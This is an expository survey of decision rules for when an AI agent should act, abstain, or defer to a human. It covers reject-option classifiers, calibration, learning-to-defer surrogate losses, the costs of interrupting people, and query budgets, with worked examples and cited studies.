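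In *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, Geist and Wilkinson analysed how error rates varied with rejection rates for digit readers from more than 25 organisations. An ideal reader would reject only the digits it had misread, so each rejection would prevent one error. A simple curve fitted the results very well for rejection rates of up to 15%, but Geist and Wilkinson describe the rejection process it corresponds to as inherently inefficient.

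### Setting a price or a limit

Chow's rule requires the designer to set a penalty for each abstention. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) notes that this can be hard when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, for example when errors harm patients and abstentions take up staff time. The designer can instead limit the share of abstentions and minimise the error rate among accepted cases, or limit that error rate and accept as many cases as possible.

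Franc and colleagues prove that all three problems have the same form of solution. The agent makes its best choice, accepts it if the expected loss is below a threshold, and abstains if the loss is above it. In the table above, the threshold is 0.2 whether the designer counts each abstention as 0.2 errors, limits abstentions to 60%, or limits errors to 10% of accepted cases. A designer who wants at most 10% errors among accepted cases might mistakenly require 90% confidence in every case, but that would produce only 5% errors and 200 needless abstentions per 1,000 cases.

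The agent may need to choose randomly among cases that fall exactly on the threshold. If 30 emails each have a 5% chance of error, 70 each have a 20% chance, and the agent can abstain on only 35, it should pick those 35 at random from the 70.

The three settings give different results when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the cases become harder, with error probabilities spread evenly from 10% to 50%. If the penalty for abstaining stays at 0.2, the agent abstains on 75% of cases. If abstentions are limited to 60% of cases, the agent has to raise its threshold to 0.26, and 18% of its accepted decisions are wrong. If errors are limited to 10% of accepted decisions, it has to abstain on practically everything. A penalty therefore suits a designer who knows how bad an abstention is relative to an error. A limit on abstentions protects the people who handle them, and a limit on errors protects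 the people affected by the agent's decisions.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores language models by treating each needless refusal as drawing on a shared budget for follow-up help. This is equivalent to deducting a fixed penalty for each needless refusal (the budget's shadow price), which the paper sets at 2 points. A correct answer earns 1 point. If a wrong answer loses 5 points, the model should answer when it is at least 50% confident, and if a wrong answer loses 20 points, it should answer when it is at least 86% confident.

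The analysis so far gives every case equal weight, so a rare kind of case has little effect on the total error. A designer may instead want each kind to count equally, for instance so that an agent can't score well by handling ordinary invoices correctly while neglecting the few fraudulent ones. *Learning to reject meets longtail learning* derives the best rule for that aim, which has a fundamentally different form from Chow's.

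### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

The main objection to Chow's rule is that it is optimal only if the agent's probability estimates are correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that errors in the estimates stop the rule from giving the best tradeoff between errors and rejections.

In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on agents that answer questions about intensive-care patients by querying a database. A separate classifier gave each answer a confidence score based on the agent's work. For the older model GPT-4o-mini, 44% of answers scored 0.9 or more, but only 71% of those were right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9, the rule requires 90% confidence to answer. Using the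 raw scores to apply that threshold would lose about 1.9 points per answer given, while abstaining would lose nothing.

Song and colleagues therefore recalibrated the scores by fitting a rising curve from score to observed accuracy. They applied the rule with penalties of 1, 4 and 9, which give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. At the 0.5 threshold, the agent answered 38% of the questions and got 73% of those right. At 0.8 it answered 17% and got 86% of those right, and at 0.9 it answered 3% and got 95% of those right. Without the rule, it answered 84% and got 48% of those right. At the two higher penalties, the full system did no better than refusing every question, within the margin of error, so the rule prevented large losses but could not make the agent useful.

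Derner cites earlier work in which a recalibration fitted in one domain made the probabilities worse in about a third of transfers to another. Probabilities can also be right on average but too coarse. For example, confidence can be estimated by asking a model the same question ten times and counting the votes, but the vote is often unanimous, and every unanimous case then gets the same probability. If that probability is below the threshold for acting, the robot never acts on a clear instruction. This happened with two of the six model configurations that Derner tested. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem.

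Fumera, Roli and Giacinto addressed errors in confidence scores by giving each class its own threshold. Suppose an agent needs to be 80% sure before it files an email, and its scores for "invoice" run ten points too high while its scores for "receipt" are accurate. Cutoffs of 90% for invoices and 80% for receipts correct the error, which no shared cutoff can do. The researchers reported better results with this method on remote-sensing images. It works only to the extent that the errors are consistent within each class.

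Another remedy is to choose the thresholds from the system's past performance instead of its probabilities. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, does this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which works even if the system's scores are not probabilities. For a medical test, the curve plots the share of ill patients that each cutoff correctly flags against the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags. Tortorella's method uses the curve and the costs to find a lower cutoff for declaring a patient healthy and an upper one for declaring a patient ill, and it rejects the cases in between.

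Tortorella tried this on a small neural network for diagnosing diabetes. With costs of 200 for a missed case, 100 for a false alarm and 12.5 for a rejection, the cutoffs were 0.10 and 0.70, and the average utility rose from −7.2 to −4.0. With error costs of 50 and 25, rejection did not raise the average utility under any of the four sets of rewards he tried. The test set was small, less than a fifth of 768 patient records. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reports that ROC-based rules are equivalent to Chow's in theory when costs depend only on a decision's type and whether it is right, but that ROC-based rules have done better on real data.

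A system can also learn when to abstain without estimating probabilities. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) observe that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. For a yes-or-no decision, they train one classifier to choose "yes" only when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8 and another to choose "no" only when that probability is below 0.2. If neither condition holds, the system abstains. But the training depends on the rejection cost, so a system trained for one ratio of c to L does not suit an agent whose stakes change from one action to the next.

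### Giving the threshold to a language model

A language model can in principle receive a new threshold with every request. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that stating the threshold lets a single model be best at every level of risk. Without a stated threshold, a model that abstains often will be better for some uses, and one that rarely abstains will be better for others.

So far, models have not reliably adjusted their behaviour in this way. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for mistakes in the prompt. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models kept answering, and their scores on hard question sets fell well below zero.

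Training can provide the missing incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above τ. The paper adds that this reward does not ensure that a model can estimate that chance accurately. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most earlier training methods of this kind fixed a single attitude to risk, so the models could not adapt to a user who needed more or less caution. Its method trains the model to adapt its decision to a confidence target stated in the prompt.

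A model that is better at answering questions is not necessarily better at deciding when to answer. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal, for example because they rested on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%. But Gemini refused 92% of the questions it should have refused, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. Gemini also scored higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights mistakes by their consequences (0.82 against 0.73). A benchmark with fewer questions that call for refusal would favour caution less. Letting models reason before they answered raised their accuracy on answerable questions but made them refuse less often when they should have. For MiMo V2.5, accuracy rose from 60% to 74%, correct refusals fell from 82% to 58%, and the overall score dropped from 0.75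 to 0.69.

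## Deferring to a human who can also be wrong

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost, but when an agent hands a decision to a person, the result depends on how often that person is wrong. Since acting alone loses pL on average and deferring costs c + qL, the agent should defer when:

(p − q)L > c

Chow's rule is the case in which q is zero. Dividing by L gives p > q + c/L, so each percentage point of human error raises the agent's threshold for asking by one percentage point. If a mistake costs 100 dollars and a query costs 5, a perfect human is worth asking when the agent's error probability is above 5%. A human who is wrong 10% of the time is worth asking only when it is above 15%. If q is larger than p, asking increases the expected loss, and higher stakes make that increase larger.

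### Error rates in the case at hand

Suppose an agent assigns each of a company's expenses to one of two budgets and can ask the office manager for help. Either mistake costs 100 dollars to fix, and asking costs 5 dollars. Most expenses are routine, and the agent knows the accounting rules better than the manager does. But the manager often remembers who ordered an unusual item.

| | Routine expenses (80%) | Unusual expenses (20%) | All expenses |
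|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error probability p | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Human error probability q | 10% | 8% | 9.6% |
| (p − q)L | −$8 | +$22 | −$2 |

The manager makes more mistakes overall, so a designer who compared only the averages would never let the agent ask, and the average loss would be 7.60 dollars per expense. Deferring every expense would cost 14.60 dollars per expense. Deferring only the unusual ones costs 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (8 + 5) = 4.20 dollars.

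Deciding when to defer also requires comparing the agent's weaknesses with the human's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" for systems that take the human's errors into account. It describes a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

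Madras and colleagues prove that if the human's loss is the same in every case, learning to defer is equivalent to abstaining at a fixed penalty. In the expenses example, c + qL is 15 dollars for routine items and 13 dollars for unusual ones, so a fixed penalty of 14 dollars would produce the right decisions for both. It would fail for a third kind of expense that the agent got wrong 30% of the time and the manager 40%.

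### Handing over the decision or taking advice

Instead of carrying out whatever the human chooses, an agent could treat the reply as advice and make the final choice itself.

Suppose there are two options, a mistake in either direction loses L, and both the agent and the human are right more than half the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the human is equally likely to be wrong whether the agent is right or wrong. If the human agrees with the agent, the agent keeps its choice. If they disagree, there are two possibilities:

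- The agent is right and the human is wrong, with probability (1 − p)q.
- The agent is wrong and the human is right, with probability p(1 − q).

The second probability minus the first is p − q. If p is larger than q, the agent should switch whenever the human disagrees, which reduces its error probability from p to q. Otherwise it should never switch. Before subtracting the query cost, the value of the advice is therefore:

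L × max(p − q, 0)

When p is larger than q, the agent follows every reply, so taking advice and handing over the decision give the same result. When q is larger than p, advice is worth nothing, and handing over the decision makes the result worse. For example, when the agent and the manager disagree about a routine expense, the agent is right about 84% of the time. Asking for advice in that case wastes 5 dollars, while handing over the decision costs the same 5 dollars and adds 8 dollars in mistakes.

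With more than two options, an agent that takes a human's advice can decide better than either would alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) describes a task with four equally likely answers, where the machine knows one of two necessary facts and the human knows the other. Suppose an agent must assign an expense to either the sales or the marketing budget, for either this year or next. The agent knows the year but not the team, and the manager knows the team but not the year. Each has to guess the missing fact, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing beforehand which of them decides can do better. If the manager tells the agent which team it was, the agent is always right.

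The manager's guess would be just as useful. If the manager says "marketing, next year" and the agent knows the expense belongs to this year, the agent can keep marketing as the team and correct the year. This works only if the agent knows which part of the answer the manager was guessing.

Pugnana and colleagues therefore compare the agent's expected loss with and without the human's input. When queries are limited, the best policy is to ask in the cases where the input reduces expected loss the most. The input can be a decision, a test result, a written note or a statement of how sure the human is.

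### When the agent and the human make the same mistakes

An agent and a human may both rely on the same misleading receipt, so the human's chance of being wrong can depend on whether the agent is wrong. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, q₀ the chance that the human is wrong when the agent is right, and q₁ the chance that the human is wrong when the agent is wrong. Deferring corrects a mistake with probability p(1 − q₁) and introduces one with probability (1 − p)q₀.

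*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example that fits this situation. One decision-maker is wrong 20% of the time. A second is wrong 10% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. If the first is the agent and the second is the human, deferring every decision to the human corrects 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of decisions and introduces errors in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so the overall error rate stays at 20%. A designer who had measured the human only on cases the agent got right would have found a 10% error rate and wrongly expected deferral to halve the number of mistakes.

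The rule (p − q)L > c still holds when the agent and the human share errors, as long as q is the human's error probability in the cases where the agent would defer. Shared errors reduce the gain from deferring because they raise q in the cases where the agent most needs help.

A human's agreement is less reassuring when it rests on the same evidence the agent used. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that an expense belongs to marketing because of a line in an email, and the manager, who is right 80% of the time, agrees. If their evidence is independent, the agent should now be 94% sure. If the manager has only read the same line, the agent should still be 80% sure. If a mistake costs 100 dollars, an agent that wrongly treats the shared evidence as independent will estimate its expected loss at 6 dollars when it is really 20.

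Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model it in people who get advice from an AI. They define the marginal value of the AI's information as the value of both parties' information minus the value of the human's alone. When the two parties' information overlaps heavily, this value is small, and double-counting the shared evidence can do more harm than the new evidence does good, so that informative advice makes the person's decisions worse. In the model the AI advises the human, but an agent that combines a human's reply with its own evidence can make the same error.

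The agent can sometimes improve q by sending the human useful information with the question. Montreuil and colleagues study systems that choose both who should decide and what information that person or model should see. A person or model that would otherwise be the wrong choice can become the right one if the information reduces its expected loss by at least the cost of providing it.

### Learning when to defer

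A designer has to estimate p and q from past cases. One simple method is to train a classifier to make the decision and a second model to predict whether the human will be right, then let either the classifier or the human decide, whichever is more likely to be right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out a weakness in this method. The classifier learns to be good on average, when it should concentrate on the cases the human will not handle. Suppose a small model can learn the rules for travel or for equipment but not both, and the manager always gets equipment right. If equipment cases are more common, a model trained on its own will tend to learn the equipment rules, even though the team would do better if it learned the travel rules.

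In 200 simulated tasks with very simple models, training the classifier and the deferral rule together raised the team's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). The advantage was only about one point for a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated human who knew half of the categories, the advantage was almost eight points (70% against 62%). Training them together therefore helps most when the model or its training data is limited.

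Joint training aims to minimise the system loss, which counts the agent's mistakes when it acts and the human's mistakes when it defers:

System loss = E[1(agent wrong) · 1(agent acts) + 1(human wrong) · 1(agent defers)]

Here E is the average over cases, and each 1(·) equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, allow the cost of deferring to be α · 1(human wrong) + β. If each agent mistake costs L, setting α = L and β = c gives the rule (p − q)L > c.

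Neural networks learn by changing their parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. This does not work when the loss is the number of mistakes, because a slight change usually leaves that number the same, and it jumps when a decision flips.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers and deferral rules that each divide the cases with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Without deferral, a perfect line is easy to find when one exists. The paper also gives an exact method for finding the best pair, but it can handle only moderately large problems.

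### An extra answer called "defer"

Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer". Let s(y) be the share it gives to the correct answer and s(defer) the share it gives to deferring. The loss for one training case is:

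−log s(y) − 1(human right) · log s(defer)

The first term rewards the model for giving probability to the correct answer. The second rewards it for giving probability to "defer" when the human was right.

Suppose that for a certain kind of case, the correct answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the human is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the shares for A, B and "defer" are in the ratio 60:40:80, or about 33%, 22% and 44%. The model picks the option with the largest share, so it defers. If the human were right only 50% of the time, the shares would be about 40%, 27% and 33%, and the model would answer A. Both choices minimise the system loss.

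A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if minimising it also minimises the system loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Madras and colleagues' earlier loss is not Bayes-consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried it on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell to zero while the human's stayed the same.

Real models can't represent every function. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if minimising it finds a pair with no errors whenever the available models include one. Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the 2020 surrogate is not realizable-consistent. When the human is right, it rewards the model for assigning probability to both "defer" and the correct answer. It therefore penalises a system that correctly defers all equipment expenses but can't predict the answers itself, and a small model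 may lose accuracy on travel expenses by learning to predict those for equipment.

Their replacement adds the two shares when the human is right, so the loss is proportional to −log(s(y) + s(defer)). The model can then get a perfect score by either answering correctly or deferring. They proved that this surrogate is realizable-consistent but could not determine whether it is also Bayes-consistent.

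In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that a surrogate loss can be both realizable H-consistent and Bayes-consistent, and they gave a family of such losses. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the results to systems that choose among several experts. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) calls this, to its authors' knowledge, the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer.

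These guarantees have made little difference to accuracy in tests. The 2024 paper compared six surrogates on three datasets, and their average accuracies on each dataset were within one percentage point of each other. The ask rates varied much more. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the photographs with labels from many people, the 2020 surrogate deferred 36% of cases and reached 96.3% accuracy, while one of the new ones deferred 23% and reached 96.6%. The tests set the query cost to zero, so nothing discouraged queries that barely improved accuracy. With a realistic c, the difference in ask rate could matter more than the difference in accuracy.

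### Training in one or two stages

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together is called one-stage training. In two-stage training, the classifier already exists and stays fixed, and only the deferral rule is learned. A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, so it would have to use the two-stage approach and couldn't make the model specialise in what its staff find difficult.

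Both approaches need cases that include the correct answer and a separate answer from the human. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of at least three radiologists as the correct answer and another radiologist's answer as the human's. If the human's own answer also serves as the correct answer, q will appear to be zero.

Collecting the human answers is itself a series of queries, so it can use up much of the time that deferral is supposed to save. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this cost when there are several experts and the correct answers are already known. For each training case, their method:

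1. picks one expert at random;
2. checks how much the deferral rules that still fit the data disagree about that expert;
3. queries the expert with a probability that rises with the disagreement;
4. gives more weight to answers that it had a low chance of collecting, so that the sample stays representative.

On ten datasets, it was about as accurate as a method that queried every expert about every case. It made 35% to 40% as many queries when there were two possible answers and fewer than 30% as many when there were more. Much of the reduction comes from querying at most one expert per case. With two experts, that alone halves the number of queries, and with 26 experts it removes 96% of them. The experts were also simulated. Each was always right about one category and guessed at random about the rest, a much simpler pattern of mistakes than a real person's.

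With a single human, another option is to collect answers for a small sample of cases and predict the rest. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for choosing which cases to sample. Mozannar and Sontag used human labels for 5,000 photographs to predict where people would err on another 50,000. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a typical human labeller and 95.1% for the method that trains the classifier separately.

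But it deferred 48% of cases, while the separately trained system deferred 21%. It made about 23 extra queries for each extra mistake it prevented, which is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than about 23 times as bad as a query.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show who is affected by the remaining mistakes. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets as offensive was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English. The gap was 3 points for the simulated human moderator, but it rose to 45 points when the system let whichever of the two was more confident decide.

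### What the human knows and the agent does not

A second person who reads the same invoice carefully may be very accurate and still tell the agent nothing new. A warehouse worker who knows nothing about budgets may have seen which team collected the delivery. In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure this difference as complementary information. Let R(·) be the best expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve using the information in brackets. The complementary information in a human's answer is then:

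R(agent's decision, human's answer) − R(agent's decision)

The value of information from asking a human is how much the answer is expected to improve on the agent's own decision. One can estimate it from past cases by comparing a model that predicts the truth from the agent's decisions alone with one that also uses the human's answers. Guo and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, using blood tests as the truth. Radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of all five AI models in the study, and each model added information to the reports.

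They also ran an experiment with 421 people in the United States to see whether complementary information improves decisions. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI model's predictions. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales. One AI model used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two models had almost the same average error (14.3% and 14.5%), but the first model's predictions contained more information that people didn't already have.

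The first model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0, and the 95% intervals overlapped. The difference was clearer among participants who saw an explanation that highlighted the facts from which the model drew its complementary information. For them, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

Judging from the averages, the second model helped slightly more than the first without this highlighting (roughly 6.3 points versus 5.9). So the extra information was useful only when people could see where it was. The researchers also built the difference between the models into the experiment, which they describe as a proof of concept. It tested people receiving advice from AI, so it doesn't show how well an agent would use advice from a person.

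People often fail to use the information an AI system gives them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed judgments by more than 5,000 people on whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's prediction, their final judgments contained only about 30%.

When an agent hands over a decision along with its own opinion, much of what it knew may therefore go unused. In some cases it would do better to ask the person what they noticed and combine the evidence itself. In a related approach, *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to point out useful details in a text that existing decisions don't reflect.

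## What a question costs: interruption, delay and a limited number of questions

The rules so far treat the query cost c as a known number, such as the 3 dollars for asking about the folder. If the owner's time is worth 60 dollars an hour, 3 dollars covers three minutes, perhaps one to read the question and reply, and two to get back into other work. But c also includes the delay if the agent's task stalls until the reply comes, and the annoyance of being interrupted.

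Researchers have measured how long people take to answer a question and return to their work, and have used questionnaires to measure annoyance. The loss from making the agent wait depends on the task, so most models take it as an input.

### What interruptions do to people

*If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) tested whether the moment of an interruption matters. The researchers first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and divide the tasks into steps. They predicted that good moments to interrupt would fall where many people agreed that one step ended and another began, and that the worst would fall in the middle of a step that people described in different ways.

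Sixteen people then edited documents, summarised short videos and searched for publications. In three conditions, a news paragraph filled the screen at the moment predicted to be best for an interruption, the moment predicted to be worst, or a random moment, and they had to choose a title for it before continuing. In a fourth condition, nothing interrupted them.

Participants rated annoyance 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration 49% higher. (The paper's introduction calls the 56% a reduction from worst to best, but a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% reduction.) The advantage of the best moments over random ones was less clear, since only one of the seven ratings, time pressure, differed significantly. There is therefore good evidence that an agent should avoid the worst moments, but the benefit of finding the best one is less certain.

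Timing had no significant effect on how long people spent on the main task or the interruption, or on how long they took to return to work. But the software logged events only to the second, so it could have missed small delays in returning.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interrupted people can work faster. Their 48 participants played a human resources manager who had to answer 12 emails in each of three conditions. In two of them, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged the participant every two minutes with questions about either human resources or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party.

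| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The number of errors and the politeness of the emails did not differ significantly. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster, and wrote less, to make up for the time they expected to lose. A designer who measured only the time spent on the main task would conclude that interruptions save about two minutes, and would miss the added stress. The experiment also does not support the idea that a question is less disruptive if it concerns what the person is already working on.

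A task made up of twelve short emails has many natural places to stop, so it may be unusually easy to resume. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports that, in a task with more steps to keep track of, people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. A long, difficult question can therefore delay a person's work both while they answer it and while they recover their place.

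In an office, people may also do other things before they return to an interrupted task. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people over two weeks. They attributed a switch to an email or messaging program to an alert if it happened within 15 seconds of the alert, and they counted the person as back at work after more than 15 seconds in the original application. This measure includes time spent on other things, such as reading other messages, so it can capture delays that a laboratory task leaves out. Participants already received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour during their main tasks, and an agent's questions would add to these.

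### Why the same question can be worth asking later

LookOut, the scheduling program from 1999, took account of timing as well as what the user wanted. Horvitz measured how long people looked at an email before opening their calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut used this relationship to decide how long to wait before offering help.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, developed a more general model for alerts about incoming email. The computer can't observe directly how busy someone is, so it infers a probability for each state of attention from evidence such as the calendar, recent typing and sounds in the office. It then averages the cost of interrupting over those states:

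Expected interruption cost = Σ P(state of attention) × cost of interrupting in that state

The computer sends an alert if the person would lose more by seeing the message later than by being interrupted now. An agent can use the same calculation to decide when to ask a question.

Suppose an answer is worth 8 dollars. Interrupting the owner costs 12 dollars if they are concentrating and 2 dollars if they are not, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that they are. The expected cost is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9 dollars, so the agent should not ask now. The owner will be free in ten minutes. If waiting costs 10 cents a minute, asking then has a net value of 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 dollars. If waiting costs 1 dollar a minute, the net value is 8 − 2 − 10 = −4 dollars, and the agent should act on its own judgment immediately. The example assumes that the answer will be just as useful in ten minutes, although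 answers can lose value as a task proceeds.

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible estimated such costs in dollars. Participants watched videos of themselves at work and labelled each period as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. For each level, they then said what they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption, such as a telephone call or a silent alert. These amounts can reflect annoyance as well as lost time. The researchers also trained models to forecast when a low-cost period would begin and whether it would last at least five or ten minutes, which would help an agent whose question takes that long to answer.

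Combining several questions into one interruption can reduce their total cost. Horvitz and colleagues model the value of a combined alert as the sum of its messages' values minus the cost of a single, more complicated interruption. Suppose an agent has five questions, each with an answer worth 3 dollars, and an interruption costs 4 dollars plus 1 dollar per question. A question asked alone would cost 5 dollars, more than its answer is worth, but asking all five together would cost 9 dollars for answers worth 15. Adding up the values overstates the benefit if one answer would settle several of the questions.

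An agent may not know when the person will be free. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, analyse a policy of waiting until the person is free or a time limit runs out, whichever comes first. Let f(t) be the cost of t minutes' delay, let k be the extra cost of interrupting someone who is busy, and let λ be the chance per minute that a busy person becomes free. Waiting a little longer adds delay costs at the rate f′(t), but it also has a chance of avoiding k. If λ is constant and delay becomes more expensive as time passes, the agent should stop waiting when:

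f′(t) = λk

Data from 113 Microsoft employees suggest that the wait is often short. Over three days, their 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, which makes λ about 1.4 per minute. If interrupting a busy person costs an extra 5 dollars, the agent should wait unless the delay costs more than about 7 dollars a minute. That threshold falls to about 8 cents a minute if busy spells last an hour on average.

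When the harm from delay eventually stops growing, for example because the meeting has already taken place, the agent also has to compare the best time limit with waiting indefinitely.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, used a week of email records from two people to test limits on how long alerts could be held until the person was free. A four-minute limit would have reduced the alerts that reached them while they were busy from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other. These figures probably overstate how easily an agent could find a good moment to ask a question. The employees had defined "busy" by rules about which application was active and whether anyone was talking nearby, so a person could count as free while glancing at another window. Answering a question also takes more attention than glancing at an alert.

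### Delay as a discount

Another way to model waiting is to reduce the value of success instead of subtracting a fixed cost. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 now and γ after waiting for an answer, where γ is between 0 and 1, and a failed task is worth nothing. Let s₀ be the agent's chance of success without the answer and s₁ its chance with it. The agent should ask when:

γs₁ > s₀

If an answer would raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%, the agent should ask when γ is above 0.67. Acting now is worth 0.60, while asking is worth 0.72 if γ is 0.8 and 0.54 if γ is 0.6. If the agent hands the decision to a human, s₀ is 1 − p and s₁ is 1 − q, so the condition becomes γ(1 − q) > 1 − p.

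A discount suits a task whose whole value declines with time, such as a report for a meeting this afternoon. A fixed penalty is better for the minute somebody spends replying, because that minute is worth the same however valuable the task is. If mistakes do damage, the discount formula needs another term, because without it deleting the wrong folder scores no worse than doing nothing.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a discount of this kind for agents that look up facts or run tests rather than ask people. It examines whether a language model chooses better when given the relevant probabilities in its prompt.

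In the paper's simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can guess a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the value of the prize by γ. According to the paper, the best policy is to guess the most likely box if its probability is above γ and to check it otherwise. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed this policy in 23% of 100 games without the boxes' probabilities and in 94% with them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625.

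Part of the improvement came from the probabilities themselves, since no player could have known which box to prefer without them. But the model also had to reason about the probabilities. With reasoning turned off, it followed the policy in only 20% of games, even when the prompt included them.

The policy is not always optimal. If the boxes' probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% and γ is 0.6, the policy checks the first box and earns 0.48 on average, while guessing immediately earns 0.50. The 94% figure therefore measures agreement with a reasonable rule, and the higher reward is better evidence that the model's choices improved.

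The gain was much smaller on 1,000 factual questions, where the model could answer from memory or search first. Its stated confidence had an average calibration error of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues reduced this to 3 points by recalibration, then put the corrected probabilities in the prompt. The model searched more when the penalty for searching was lower, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

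The researchers also trained the model to read data files whose format it had to guess or test. With training alone, it always ran a test before trying its code, even when tests had a relatively high cost. When it also received estimated probabilities for each format, it learned to vary its approach with the costs, but its reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. The experiments do not show whether the same would happen with questions to people, who may take an unpredictable time to reply.

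### The shadow price of a query

Sometimes a person sets a limit instead of a price, such as "ask me at most ten things today". A help budget is a limit on the number of queries an agent may make in a period. Suppose the agent faces many separate decisions and may make at most B queries. Let VoIᵢ be the value of the information from a query about decision i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's problem is:

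maximise Σ xᵢ(VoIᵢ − c), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ B

A Lagrange multiplier turns a limit into a price. Call the multiplier μ, and charge the agent μ for every query above the budget while crediting it with μ for every query it leaves unused. The expression to maximise becomes:

Σ xᵢ(VoIᵢ − c) + μ(B − Σ xᵢ) = Σ xᵢ(VoIᵢ − c − μ) + μB

The last term does not depend on the agent's choices, so the agent can consider each decision separately and ask when:

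VoIᵢ > c + μ

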